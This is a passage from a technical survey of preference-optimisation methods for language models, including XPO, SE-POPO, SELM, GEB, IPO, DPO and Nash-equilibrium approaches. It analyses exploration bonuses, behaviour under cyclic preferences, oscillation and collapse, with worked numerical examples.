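β · (average of log π − log π* under π₀) + (average of e under π) − (average of e under π₀)

The first term compares the gain that π predicts with the true gain. If π is optimistic, this term is zero or negative. The remaining term is the error π makes in predicting the reward difference between one of its own responses and one from the reference policy, which is the pair that XPO compares next. So a policy with a large shortfall must be mispredicting the comparisons it is about to generate, and those comparisons correct it. Coverability limits how often the learner can make such errors.

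The reward enters at four points:

- **The loss.** The DPO loss measures how likely the observed labels are, but only if win probabilities follow Bradley-Terry. The proof also needs some policy in Π to match the true win probabilities.
- **The identity between policy and reward.** The formula that turns low probabilities into a high V assigns each response one number, r(y), whatever its opponent.
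- **The regret decomposition.** Both the shortfall and the error e(y) refer to the true reward.
- **The final choice.** XPO returns the policy with the highest penalised reward, which Xie and colleagues suggest estimating from validation data.

The identity and the decomposition follow from algebra and hold for any reward function. The Bradley-Terry model connects that reward to the judge's choices. If no reward function can predict those choices, XPO still runs, but the theorem no longer applies.

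### When rewards are far apart

The factor e^(2R) is the most worrying part of the guarantee. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of this factor, so each extra unit of reward range multiplies that number by e⁴, or about 55. Wide reward ranges are common in practice. For example, if a question has one correct answer, that answer should beat a wrong one nearly every time, which under Bradley-Terry means a large reward gap.

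Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that this is a weakness of the algorithms and not just of the proofs. It arises because σ is nearly flat far from zero. A response wins 99.3% of the time when its reward is 5 above its opponent's, and 99.8% when it is 6 above. Telling those two cases apart takes roughly 60 times as many comparisons as telling an even match from an advantage of 1.

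XPO has this problem because it always compares the learner's responses with those of the reference policy, a choice the theorem relies on. As the learner improves, it wins almost every comparison, so the labels provide less and less information about which of its own responses is best.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, runs in stages. The first opponent is the reference policy, and the policy learned in each stage becomes the opponent for the next. Within a stage, a subroutine called POPO adds a bonus to the DPO loss for a high predicted win rate against the current opponent. This bases the optimism on win rates, which can't exceed 1, instead of on rewards.

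The proof depends on a lemma that bounds gaps in reward by gaps in win rate. If a response y is at most 1 unit of reward better than the opponent's response y′, then the gap in reward between y and the best response is at most 20R times the gap between their win probabilities against y′. So once the opponent is good enough, a small gap in win rate guarantees a small gap in reward.

Early opponents are too weak for the lemma to apply, but POPO still finds a policy that beats them by a clear margin, which means its reward is higher by at least some constant. After about R stages, the opponent is strong enough for the lemma to apply. The resulting bound on the number of comparisons grows as R⁷. At R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000, while e^(4R) is about 485 million, although the two bounds also differ in their other factors.

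The main theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, though Chen and colleagues relax this in an extension, and it requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T. POPO returns a uniform mixture of its policies, so unlike XPO, it doesn't need to choose a final policy by reward. But the argument that the policies improve from stage to stage still depends on a reward, because without one, a policy that beats its predecessor may not beat the policy before that.

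In practice, Chen and colleagues simplified the bonus because computing the predicted win rate requires fresh samples from the policy during training, which they found extremely slow. They dropped the part that needs these samples and kept a term that lowers the probability of the opponent's responses. They prove that this changes the bonus by at most β/2 times a KL divergence, so the guarantee still holds when β is small. The simplified bonus closely resembles XPO's.

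### SELM, VPO and a bonus that cancels

Two other methods with similar formulas appeared at almost the same time as XPO. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that many reward models fit the same comparisons about equally well. Its method, SELM, favours reward models whose best response has a high reward, measured relative to the reference policy's average reward and minus the usual KL penalty. Solving for the best policy and substituting it back into the loss gives the DPO loss plus αβ times the average of log π(y) over the reference policy's responses. This added term is the same as XPO's except for its weight.

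The methods differ more in how they run. SELM trains in three rounds and uses the latest model as the new reference policy after each one, so the extra term pushes the model away from its own recent answers. It also takes most of its comparisons from an existing dataset. For each prompt, it ranks one new response with the dataset's preferred and rejected responses, then trains on the best and worst of the three.

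VPO, by Cen and colleagues (2024), assumes a calibration distribution under which the average reward is zero, and it lowers the probability of responses from that distribution. Its implementation uses rejected responses instead. Li, Oh and Li (2025) point out in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that rejected responses needn't have an average reward of zero, so the implementation doesn't match the theory. According to Xie and colleagues, VPO's guarantee covers only linear problems and depends exponentially on the KL weight.

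Li and colleagues also make a more basic criticism. They consider a bonus equal to V itself, the best penalised reward, with nothing subtracted from it. They prove that under the usual KL penalty this bonus has no effect on the policy:

1. V equals β times the log of the average of exp(r(y)/β) under π₀.
2. DPO represents the reward as r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), so exp(r(y)/β) becomes π(y)/π₀(y).
3. The average of π(y)/π₀(y) under π₀ is the sum of π(y) over all responses, which is 1.
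4. V is therefore β log 1 = 0 for every policy.

The bonus adds a constant to the loss, and the learner ends up with the same policies as under plain DPO.

A high V is meaningless unless the zero point of the reward scale is fixed, because comparisons depend only on differences in reward. In the earlier example with the novel answer, rewards of 0 and 1 give V = 0.181. Rewards of −0.181 and 0.819 describe the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, but give V = 0. DPO's substitution always picks the version with V = 0. The gain over the reference policy is 0.171 in both versions.

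The lemma doesn't cover the terms that SELM, VPO and XPO use in training. Li and colleagues attribute the bare bonus to SELM and VPO, and Chen and colleagues summarize all three methods with the same formula. But SELM subtracts the reference policy's average reward and VPO uses its calibration distribution, and each of these fixes the zero point. XPO's term comes from the identity between policy and reward and, like SELM's, measures the gain over the reference policy. Li and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they count all three terms as valid special cases of their own method. Their broader claim that existing bonuses fail to produce optimism is true of the simplified formula but not of these losses.

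The bare bonus does worse when a different penalty replaces the usual KL divergence. Li and colleagues work out what it becomes, leaving out constants:

| Penalty | Bonus, averaged over the reference policy's responses |
|---|---|
| Usual (reverse) KL | constant |
| Forward KL | log(π(y)/π₀(y)) |
| Hellinger distance | √(π(y)/π₀(y)) |

Under both alternatives, the bonus is largest when π equals π₀, so it pulls the learner back towards responses that the reference policy already produces. With forward KL, the bonus is XPO's term with the sign reversed. Li and colleagues prove that the bonus has the same effect for a wider family of divergences, including Pearson's χ².

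The idea behind SELM's correction extends beyond the usual KL penalty, although its simple formula doesn't. Li and colleagues argue that the correction can't be extended this way. The penalty is zero at the reference policy, so the best penalised reward is at least the reference policy's average reward. The two are equal only if the reference policy is already optimal. Subtracting that average therefore makes the bonus smallest at the reference policy, whichever of these divergences serves as the penalty. This suggests that the failure comes from the missing zero point more than from the choice of divergence.

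### A general exploratory bonus

Li and colleagues' remedy is the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB). They count a bonus as optimistic if it pushes a response's probability up more strongly the less often past policies have sampled that response. In practice, they use the reference policy in place of the past policies.

To pass the test, GEB replaces the reward inside the bonus with a quantity that can also depend on π₀, chosen to offset the pull of the penalty. Under the usual KL penalty, the result is simple. The bonus is the average, over the reference policy's responses, of some function u that falls as π(y) rises and always stays above 1:

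| Choice of u | Bonus, leaving out constants |
|---|---|
| 2 − π(y) | −π(y) |
| 1/π(y) | 1/π(y) |
| 1 − log π(y) | −log π(y), as in XPO and SELM |

All of these bonuses lower the probability of the reference policy's responses, but −π(y) applies the same pressure at every probability, while 1/π(y) applies the most to responses that are already rare. A 200-token answer can easily have a probability near 10⁻⁸⁰, so the bonuses also differ enormously in size, and each needs its own weight. For other divergences, GEB provides bonuses that pass the test the bare bonus fails.

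The test is a weaker standard than XPO's theorem. It treats a response as unexplored if the reference policy rarely produces it, even if the learner has since compared it thousands of times. Li and colleagues allow later policies to replace the reference policy, which would help. But passing the test only shows that the bonus pushes in the right direction, and Li and colleagues don't prove a bound on how many comparisons GEB needs to find a good policy.

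The implementation also applies the bonus only to rejected responses, to avoid making preferred ones less likely. This weakens the connection to optimism because the average no longer covers all of the reference policy's responses. The DPO loss already tends to lower the probability of rejected responses relative to preferred ones, and the restricted bonus strengthens this effect.

Li and colleagues simulated a problem with 1,000 options in which the reference policy rarely picks the best one, and ran each method for 5,000 rounds of 32 comparisons. DPO settled on an inferior option, while three versions of GEB found the best one. The simulation compared GEB only with DPO, so it is evidence for deliberate exploration but doesn't show whether the new bonuses improve on XPO's.

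## Where these methods end up when preferences cycle

XPO's guarantee no longer applies when preferences cycle. Where the algorithm ends up then depends mainly on the comparator distribution, from which the opposing response in each comparison is drawn. This dependence is easiest to see when the distribution is fixed.

### A fixed opponent

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without rewards and works directly on win rates. If μ is the comparator distribution, IPO looks for the policy π that maximises

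average chance that π beats μ − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

With μ fixed, each response y has a single number q(y), its chance of beating a response from μ. This number can take the place of the reward in the formula for the optimal RLHF policy:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(q(y)/β) / Z

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that this is the unique solution for every preference matrix, with or without cycles. (This is a different group from the one that designed SE-POPO.) To reach it, the learner samples both responses from μ and, when response w beats response l, trains on the loss

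( log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) − 1/(2β) )²

If i beats j with probability P, the target for the difference between their log-ratios is 1/(2β) with probability P and −1/(2β) otherwise, so the average target is (P − ½)/β. In a cycle, no set of log-ratios can match all of these averages. Minimizing the squared loss fits them as closely as possible, which makes each response's log-ratio its win rate against μ divided by β, plus a constant.

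So IPO always has an answer, but the answer depends on μ. In the running example, A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.6 and C beats A with 0.7. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.01, three choices of μ lead to three different favourites:

| Comparator weights on A, B, C | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | IPO's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.53 | A (97%) |
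| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.60 | C (over 99%) |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.51 | B (95%) |

These methods favour C when the comparator mostly gives A, because C beats A, and favour B when it mostly gives C. A developer could therefore end up with any of the three responses by changing the data source, even if nobody's preferences change.

### Fitting rewards to a cycle

DPO and RLHF have the same problem. Suppose again that both responses in each comparison come from μ. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards then satisfy, for every response i,

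sum over j of μ(j) · P(i beats j) = sum over j of μ(j) · σ(r(i) − r(j))

The left side is i's actual win rate against μ, and the right side is the win rate that the rewards predict. The right side rises with r(i), so the fit gives higher rewards to responses with higher win rates against μ.

When μ is uniform, this ranking is the Borda ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for unlimited data and a reward function that can take any form. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use terms from voting theory to describe RLHF without a KL penalty as implementing the "maximal Borda rule" and Nash learning as implementing "maximal lotteries", another name for the von Neumann winner.

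In the running example, uniform sampling gives rewards of about 0.69 for A, 0 for B and 0.55 for C. These rewards predict that A beats C 53% of the time, but C actually beats A 70% of the time. Collecting more data the same way would not correct the rewards.

Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's solution is the same for every comparator distribution only if the preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly. If nearly all comparisons are between i and j, the fit has to reproduce the win rate for that pair. A solution that is the same for every comparator would therefore have to reproduce every pair's win rate, which is possible only with Bradley-Terry preferences. So the solution depends on the comparator whenever preferences depart from Bradley-Terry, including the many cases that involve no cycle.

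Gaps in the data have an even cruder effect, because they can determine which option ranks first. If the running example has no comparisons between A and C, Bradley-Terry fits the other two pairs perfectly and ranks A first. If the comparisons between A and B are missing instead, B ranks first, and if those between B and C are missing, C does. In each case, the missing pair is the only one the winner loses. Pásztor and colleagues make the same point about a cycle from a divided population, where the fitted reward, and therefore the optimal policy, depends on which pairs the dataset includes.

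A badly chosen comparator can also keep a Condorcet winner from ranking first. For every fixed μ that gives all responses some weight, Chen and colleagues construct a preference matrix in which one response beats all the others but IPO ranks another response higher. In another of their constructions, the best response barely beats each rival, while each rival almost always beats those below it. If μ concentrates on a response in the middle of the order, the rivals above that response have win rates near 1, while the best response has a win rate near 0.5. A developer can put the best response in any position except last by changing which response μ concentrates on.

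Conversely, if a Condorcet winner exists, some μ ranks it first. Sampling the winner almost all the time is enough, because the winner ties with itself and every other response loses to it. Choosing such a μ requires either knowing the winner in advance or using a comparator that moves towards better responses as the learner finds them.

If the preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, IPO gets the order right for every comparator μ. So the choice of μ can change the ranking only when this condition fails, as it always does when preferences cycle.

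### XPO's mixed opponent

XPO pairs each response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, so half of its responses come from a fixed policy and the other half from one that changes during training.

We derive below where these methods end up on a small cycle. The derivation is our own, not a published theorem. It assumes unlimited comparisons, a learner that can represent every policy, and a reference policy that gives every response nonzero probability.

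Let ν be the average of all past policies. Responses i and j then meet with frequency

n(i, j) = ν(i)π₀(j) + ν(j)π₀(i)

and the best Bradley-Terry fit satisfies, for every i,

sum over j of n(i, j) · [ P(i beats j) − σ(r(i) − r(j)) ] = 0

The next policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). If the policies converge, their running average converges to the same limit. Any limit must therefore be a distribution ν that the fit and reweighting map back to itself.

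The condition leaves out XPO's optimism term, α · log π(ỹ), where ỹ is the reference policy's response, because the term's influence fades over a long run. Raising a reward by one unit changes log π by up to 1/β, so the term's influence on the rewards is about α/β per comparison. In Xie and colleagues' theorem, α is proportional to β and shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T rounds, so this influence shrinks too, while that of the DPO loss does not. Optimism therefore affects which responses the learner tries but not where it can settle. If α/β were held constant, the term would also shift the limit.

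If the policy settles on a single response y as β approaches zero, nearly all the useful comparisons are between y and a response from the reference policy. Each rival j is compared almost only with y, so the fitted reward difference r(j) − r(y) equals the log-odds of j beating y. If some rival beats y, its reward is higher than y's, and at a small enough β the next policy switches to that rival. So XPO can settle on y only if nothing beats y. Without ties, this makes y a Condorcet winner, so when there is no Condorcet winner, no single response can be a stable limit.

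The running example with a uniform reference policy shows what can be. As β approaches zero, all responses that keep a share of the limit must have the same reward. Try a mixture of B and C, with a share b for B, and set both rewards to zero. The condition for A becomes

σ(r(A)) = 0.9b + 0.3(1 − b) = 0.3 + 0.6b

Substituting this into the condition for B gives b(1 − b) = 1/6, so b is either 0.21 or 0.79. At 0.79, A's reward would be above zero and the policy would switch to A, which rules this solution out. Mixtures of A and B, of A and C, and of all three have no solution. The only possible limit is therefore 21% B and 79% C.

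This mixture is none of the three kinds of winner. It never plays A, the Borda winner, and it isn't the von Neumann winner because B beats it 58% of the time. Its duality gap is 0.08, compared with 0.07 for the uniform reference policy, so XPO would end up with a slightly worse worst-case win rate than it started with.

The limit also depends on the reference policy:

| Reference weights on A, B, C | XPO's stationary mixture | Best reply | Best reply's win rate |
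|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | B 21%, C 79% | B | 58% |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | B 6%, C 94% | B | 59% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | A 21%, B 79% | A | 82% |

In the last row, the reference policy mostly gives C, so B gets a high reward because it beats C. A beats B nine times out of ten, but only one comparison in ten is between A and B, which is too few for A's fitted reward to be clearly higher.

No one has proved that XPO converges to these mixtures, but there is some reason to expect it. With a uniform reference policy, the fit gives B a lower reward than C when B's share of the past responses is slightly above 21%, and a higher reward when it is slightly below. Small errors in B's share therefore correct themselves, but this doesn't show that XPO gets close to the mixture. At a small β, the individual policies may also switch for a long time between almost always giving B and almost always giving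 C, so that B's share is 21% only when averaged over the policies. Choosing the final policy by its reward, as XPO does, is also meaningless here.

### An opponent that moves with the policy

The other natural choice is to sample both responses from the current policy. For IPO, a policy that reproduces itself under this sampling must satisfy

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(q(y)/β) / Z

where q(y) is now y's chance of beating a response from π itself.

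This is the equilibrium condition of the preference game with a KL penalty for each player. If the opponent is fixed, its penalty is constant, so the IPO formula with that opponent as μ gives a player's best reply. A policy that satisfies this condition is a best reply to itself, so it is the game's only equilibrium. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove this for Online IPO in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. They also show that Online IPO's average gradient is the same as that of self-play, in which a policy improves by playing against a copy of itself. They call the result perhaps surprising, since IPO wasn't designed with games in mind.

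Online DPO generally has different fixed points. Calandriello and colleagues show that when there are only two responses, the game's equilibrium is a stationary point of Online DPO only if the two are evenly matched. For example, suppose one response beats the other 90% of the time, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1. The better response then has probability 60% at the equilibrium but 90% under Online DPO, because DPO uses the log-odds of winning and the game uses the probability.

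This difference disappears as β approaches zero. All responses that Online DPO still uses must then have equal rewards, so the fit predicts that each wins half the time against the policy. At the best fit, predicted and actual win rates are equal, so each does win half the time. Responses that the policy no longer uses have lower or equal rewards and win at most half the time. No response beats the policy, so the policy is a von Neumann winner. With on-policy sampling, IPO and DPO therefore both have the right target on a cycle when β is small. XPO misses this target because one of its two responses always comes from the reference policy.

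### Why training can circle the equilibrium

A fixed point is of little use if training moves away from it. Suppose a learner collects fresh comparisons from its current policy in each round and uses the exact IPO solution as its next policy. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability ½ + a, and the reference policy is uniform. By symmetry, the equilibrium is also uniform.

1. Move a small probability d from B to A, so that the policy differs from the equilibrium by (d, −d, 0).
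2. Against this policy, the win rates of A and B fall by ad and C's rises by 2ad.
3. Near the uniform policy, IPO turns a change in win rates into a change in probabilities by dividing by 3β. The next policy is therefore off by (−ad, −ad, 2ad)/(3β).
4. Another round gives (−d, d, 0) · a²/(3β²).

Two rounds reverse the error's direction and multiply its size by a²/(3β²), so the error grows whenever β is below a/√3. For a win probability of 0.8, a is 0.3 and this threshold is about 0.17.

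When β is well below the threshold, the swings are large. At β = 0.1, a learner that always gives A at first switches to a policy that gives C 95% of the time, then to one that gives B 93% of the time, then to one that gives A 91% of the time. Each policy is the best reply to the previous one under the KL penalty, but is itself easy to beat.

The same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.12 for the running example. At that β, the equilibrium plays A, B and C with probabilities of about 30%, 20% and 50%, which still differs noticeably from the von Neumann winner's 14%, 29% and 57%. C beats this equilibrium mixture 54% of the time. An equilibrium closer to the von Neumann winner requires a smaller β, which makes this procedure unstable.

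Chen and colleagues analyse a more general version with two extra settings. A share λ of the sampling comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed distribution. A refresh share ρ controls how closely the reference policy follows the learner, so that each round's reference is proportional to π^ρ · π₀^(1−ρ). For the symmetric cycle with uniform fixed distributions, they prove that the equilibrium is unstable if

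ρ² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1

A fixed reference policy and fully on-policy sampling correspond to ρ = 0 and λ = 1, which gives the threshold just derived. If the learner's latest policy always becomes the new reference, then ρ = 1, and the equilibrium is unstable at every β as long as any sampling is on-policy.

Chen and colleagues therefore recommend a smaller refresh share. That is good advice at a given β, but refreshing also changes the learner's target equilibrium. With fully on-policy sampling, the fixed point is the equilibrium for a KL weight of (1 − ρ)β. For example, ρ = 0.9 with β = 0.5 has the same fixed point as a fixed reference policy with β = 0.05. When a is 0.3, the left side of the condition is 0.93 in the first case and 12 in the second. So frequent refreshing with a large KL weight can make a learner stable at an equilibrium where full re-solving would oscillate, because each round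 changes the policy less. Methods built to converge rely on similarly gradual updates.

DPO oscillates more easily. Chen and colleagues prove that its condition for the same cycle has 16a² in place of a², which makes the threshold for β four times as high, or about 0.69 for a win probability of 0.8. The factor of four arises because log-odds change four times as fast as the probability near even odds.

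### When convergence is certain

For IPO on any preference matrix, Chen and colleagues also prove that the policies converge to a unique fixed point from every starting point if

ρ + λN/(2β) < 1

Here N is the spectral norm of the preference matrix after subtracting one half from every entry, which is the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch a vector. For the symmetric cycle with a win probability of 0.8, a fixed reference policy and on-policy sampling, the condition requires β to be above 0.26. When β is between 0.17 and 0.26, small errors die out, but the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence from a distant starting point.

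The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of responses grows. A developer who knows nothing about the preferences can only assume that N is at most (K − 1)/2 for K responses. With 1,000 responses, a fixed reference policy and on-policy sampling, β would have to be above about 250. Win rates differ by at most 1, so a penalty that large would keep the policy almost identical to the reference. The bound on N is lower if most pairs tie, because it counts only the responses that don't tie with a given response.

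The corresponding theorem for DPO is even stricter. The minimum β it requires depends on the inverse square of the lowest sampling probability guaranteed to every response. With three responses, a fixed reference policy, and data drawn half from the current policy and half from a uniform distribution, β must be at least 72. The symmetric cycle in this setting becomes unstable only when β is below about 0.35. DPO may well converge for values of β between these two thresholds, but there is no proof that it does.

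### Collapse when there is no cycle

Without cycles, repeated training can instead drive the policy toward a single response. Chen and colleagues prove this for preferences with a consistent order, in which each response does at least as well as the next one against every opponent and strictly better against at least one. If the learner's latest policy always becomes the new reference and some of the data come from a fixed distribution, the probability of the top response approaches 1 at any β. If the reference is only partly refreshed, that probability stays below 1 but gets closer to it as β shrinks or the refresh share rises. They prove similar results for DPO.

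The policy's loss of diversity is called "entropy collapse" and treated as a failure. By win rate alone, collapsing onto the top response is correct, since that response beats all the others. The practical danger is that each round's KL penalty only limits the distance from the previous policy, so the policy can drift arbitrarily far from the original model, including into regions where the judge is unreliable. A developer who wants varied answers would also dislike the result, whatever the win rate.

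Even a single round of training can increase concentration. Chen and colleagues prove that if preferences follow Bradley-Terry and there are a few good responses among many poor ones, sampling the better responses more often widens the gaps between the good ones in IPO's solution. Their DPO result is weaker because it covers only small changes in the sampling and only weighted averages of the gaps.

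### Simulations on rated responses

Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset of responses that people rated on five criteria, such as helpfulness and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses to a prompt, they picked one of the five criteria at random and used σ to convert the difference in ratings into a win probability. They kept the 118 resulting matrices that had a cycle and the 4,924 that satisfied strong transitivity.

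The ratings come from people, but the cycles come from changing the criterion between comparisons, as they did in the UltraFeedback examples. So the share of matrices with cycles, 1.6%, isn't an estimate of how often human preferences cycle, and Chen and colleagues claim too much when they say that oscillation arises broadly in matrices "generated from real human feedback". The simulations applied the exact IPO or DPO solution to four-by-four tables for up to 3,000 rounds and involved no language models.

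Within those limits, the results mostly match the theory. In one example, three responses form a symmetric cycle with win probabilities of 0.73, and a fourth never beats any of them. With half the sampling on-policy and a refresh share of 0.45, the policy oscillated at a KL weight of 1/16 (0.0625), as the condition for a three-way cycle predicts for weights below about 0.075. It converged at larger weights.

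Averaged over all 118 cyclic matrices, oscillations under IPO grew as the refresh share rose or the KL weight fell, but the amounts varied widely between matrices. One reason may be that Chen and colleagues count a matrix as cyclic even if it has a Condorcet winner, which a learner should be able to settle on.

Under DPO, the refresh share had little effect on the oscillations on average, but a smaller KL weight or more on-policy sampling made them larger. This differs noticeably from the formula for the symmetric cycle, where the refresh share matters for both methods.

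On the transitive matrices, more on-policy sampling slightly raised the final entropy under both methods. This was surprising because Chen and colleagues list it among the causes of collapse. The result does not strictly contradict their claim, since their theorem only gives a lower bound on the top response's probability, but it suggests that on-policy sampling matters less for collapse than the KL weight does.

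Chen and colleagues tested whether the patterns survive noise by replacing each win probability in the two example matrices with the result of five simulated comparisons, and repeated this 50 times. Convergence, oscillation and collapse all still appeared. With a small KL weight, DPO sometimes followed erratic paths even when the original preferences were strongly transitive. They attribute this partly to DPO's sensitivity to sampling noise. Accidental cycles are another possible cause, since five comparisons can easily rank a close pair in the wrong order, and each noisy matrix stayed fixed for the whole run. A learner that keeps reusing a small set of labels could therefore oscillate because of a cycle that isn't in anyone's preferences.

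## Methods that seek a Nash equilibrium

A linear program finds the von Neumann winner when the preference matrix is known and the list of options is short. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) applies this to language models without training. It samples N responses to a prompt, has a preference model compare every pair, and solves the N-by-N game. The solution can only mix the sampled responses. Training a model to play the equilibrium over all possible responses requires an update rule that improves the policy step by step, and some of the most natural rules never converge, even when the win probabilities are known exactly.

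### What the KL penalty costs

In the preference game between two policies, the first player's payoff is P(π ≻ π′), the probability that a response from π beats one from π′. With a KL penalty for each player, the payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π₀)

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* identifies the equilibrium of this penalised game as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from 1995 that models players as more likely to choose better options, but not certain to.

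Without the penalty, no opponent beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time. With it, some opponent nearly always does. Let π be the penalised equilibrium and q(y) the chance that response y beats it. Since π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(q(y)/β), a little algebra gives

q(y) = ½ + β · [ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

The bracket averages to zero under π, so unless it is zero for every response, it is positive for some, and those responses beat the policy more than half the time. If the reference policy gives every response some probability, the only exception is when the reference policy was already a von Neumann winner.

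In the running example, A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.6 and C beats A with 0.7. With a uniform reference policy, the penalised equilibria are:

| β | A | B | C | Best reply | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 30% | 35% | A | 55% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 20% | 52% | C | 54% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 27% | 58% | C | 50.4% |

The problem can occur without cycles. In the earlier example with two responses, the equilibrium gives the better response only 60% of the time, while a policy that always gave it would win 66% of the time.

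A small β appears to be good enough in the table, but this is less clear for language models. Suppose the reference policy's usual answers all tie with one another, and a rare answer with probability 10⁻⁸⁰ beats each of them 90% of the time. At β = 0.01, the equilibrium policy multiplies the rare answer's probability by e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, but still almost never gives it. A developer may want this, because the preference model may be less accurate far from the reference policy, as Munos and colleagues point out.

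### One learner playing itself

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the penalty and simplify sparring, in which two learners play each other. Both learners face the same symmetric game, so if they start from the same policy and use the same rule, they make identical updates for ever. One learner playing against its own current policy is therefore enough. Their method, SPO, rewards each response with its win rate against that policy. For a table of probabilities, this gives the multiplicative weights update:

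π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · q_t(y))

Here q_t(y) is the chance that y beats a response from π_t, η is the step size, and ∝ means "proportional to".

Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies over T rounds approaches a von Neumann winner at a rate of about 1/√T. The rate improves to about 1/T if one option beats all the others by a clear margin and no other margin is larger. The individual policies can behave quite differently from their average.

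Take the running example with η = 5 and a uniform starting policy. Against that policy, A wins 56.7% of the time, B 40% and C 53.3%. Multiplying each probability of 1/3 by exp(5 × win rate) and rescaling gives 44%, 19% and 37%. Against this new policy, the win rates are 50.2%, 36.2% and 56.9%, so C gains the most in the next round. Continuing in the same way:

| Round | A | B | C | KL distance from equilibrium |
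|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 44% | 19% | 37% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 42% | 9% | 49% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 29% | 5% | 67% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 3% | 5% | 92% | 0.45 |
| 16 | 5% | 82% | 13% | 0.68 |
| 20 | 87% | 2% | 12% | 1.48 |

C takes over because it beats A, then B because it beats C, then A because it beats B. By round 20, C would beat the current policy 67% of the time. But the average of all 21 policies puts 20% on A, 30% on B and 50% on C, which is already close to the equilibrium's 14%, 29% and 57%. No response beats the average policy more than about 52% of the time.

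A short calculation explains the widening circles. Let π* be the equilibrium and let Z_t be the constant that rescales the probabilities, which is the average of exp(η · q_t(y)) under π_t. One update changes the distance from equilibrium by

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − η · P(π* ≻ π_t)

In a three-way cycle, π* wins exactly half the time against every policy, so the last term is η/2. The first term is at least η/2, because the log of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents. The distance therefore never shrinks at any step size, and smaller steps only slow its growth.

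The average converges because no probability can exceed 1. If some response kept beating the average of the past policies by a fixed margin, its weight would grow exponentially and eventually pass that limit. For K options and a uniform start, this argument bounds every response's win rate against the average policy by

½ + η/8 + log K/(ηT)

With η proportional to 1/√T, the excess over one half shrinks as 1/√T.

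Swamy and colleagues saw the same circling in a simulated four-legged robot. They defined a preference under which each finishing position loses to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, so no direction is best. During training, the robot's finishing position moved in full circles. Averaged over the run, the directions were consistent with the theorem. But the practical version of SPO returns the single policy that does best on validation data, and the theorem doesn't cover that policy.

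Adding opponents doesn't necessarily prevent oscillation. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) attribute oscillation partly to having only one opponent, so they have n policies compete. But if all n policies start out the same, the basic update reduces to multiplicative weights, and its guarantee also covers only the average policy over iterations.

### Using the penalty to stop the circling

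The penalty weakens the equilibrium's guarantee, but it also pulls the policy inwards every round, and this can outweigh the drift. Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, has two steps per round:

1. Form an opponent μ_t by mixing the current policy with the reference policy: μ_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π₀(y)^(ηβ).
2. Reweight that mixture by each response's win rate against it: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ μ_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ μ_t)).

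With a step size of 2/(β(t + 2)), the last policy's KL distance from the penalised equilibrium after T rounds is provably at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.01 with this bound takes about 80,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 8 million at β = 0.01.

The step size η has to shrink because the opponent is a mixture, μ_t. If η stays constant, a policy that the update leaves unchanged is the best reply to μ_t, which generally differs from that policy, and the proof allows an error of up to 2η/β. The neural-network version keeps the mixing share constant. As Calandriello and colleagues describe it, a share of 0 gives self-play and a share of 1 gives training against a fixed opponent. Any share above 0 generally shifts the policy away from the equilibrium.

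INPO avoids this by using the current policy as the opponent. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, a different group from the one behind SELM, use the update

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π₀(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η · q_t(y))

They also show how to carry it out without estimating any response's win rate. The learner samples two responses from π_t, asks which is better, and, when w beats l, trains on the loss

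( log(π(w)/π(l)) − ηβ log(π₀(w)/π₀(l)) − (1 − ηβ) log(π_t(w)/π_t(l)) − η/2 )²

This is the IPO loss, except that its reference is a blend of the latest policy and the original reference policy. With unlimited comparisons, its minimiser is exactly π_{t+1}. Zhang and colleagues prove that the last policy approaches the penalised equilibrium at a rate of 1/T, assuming that the log-ratios between the policies and the reference policy stay bounded.

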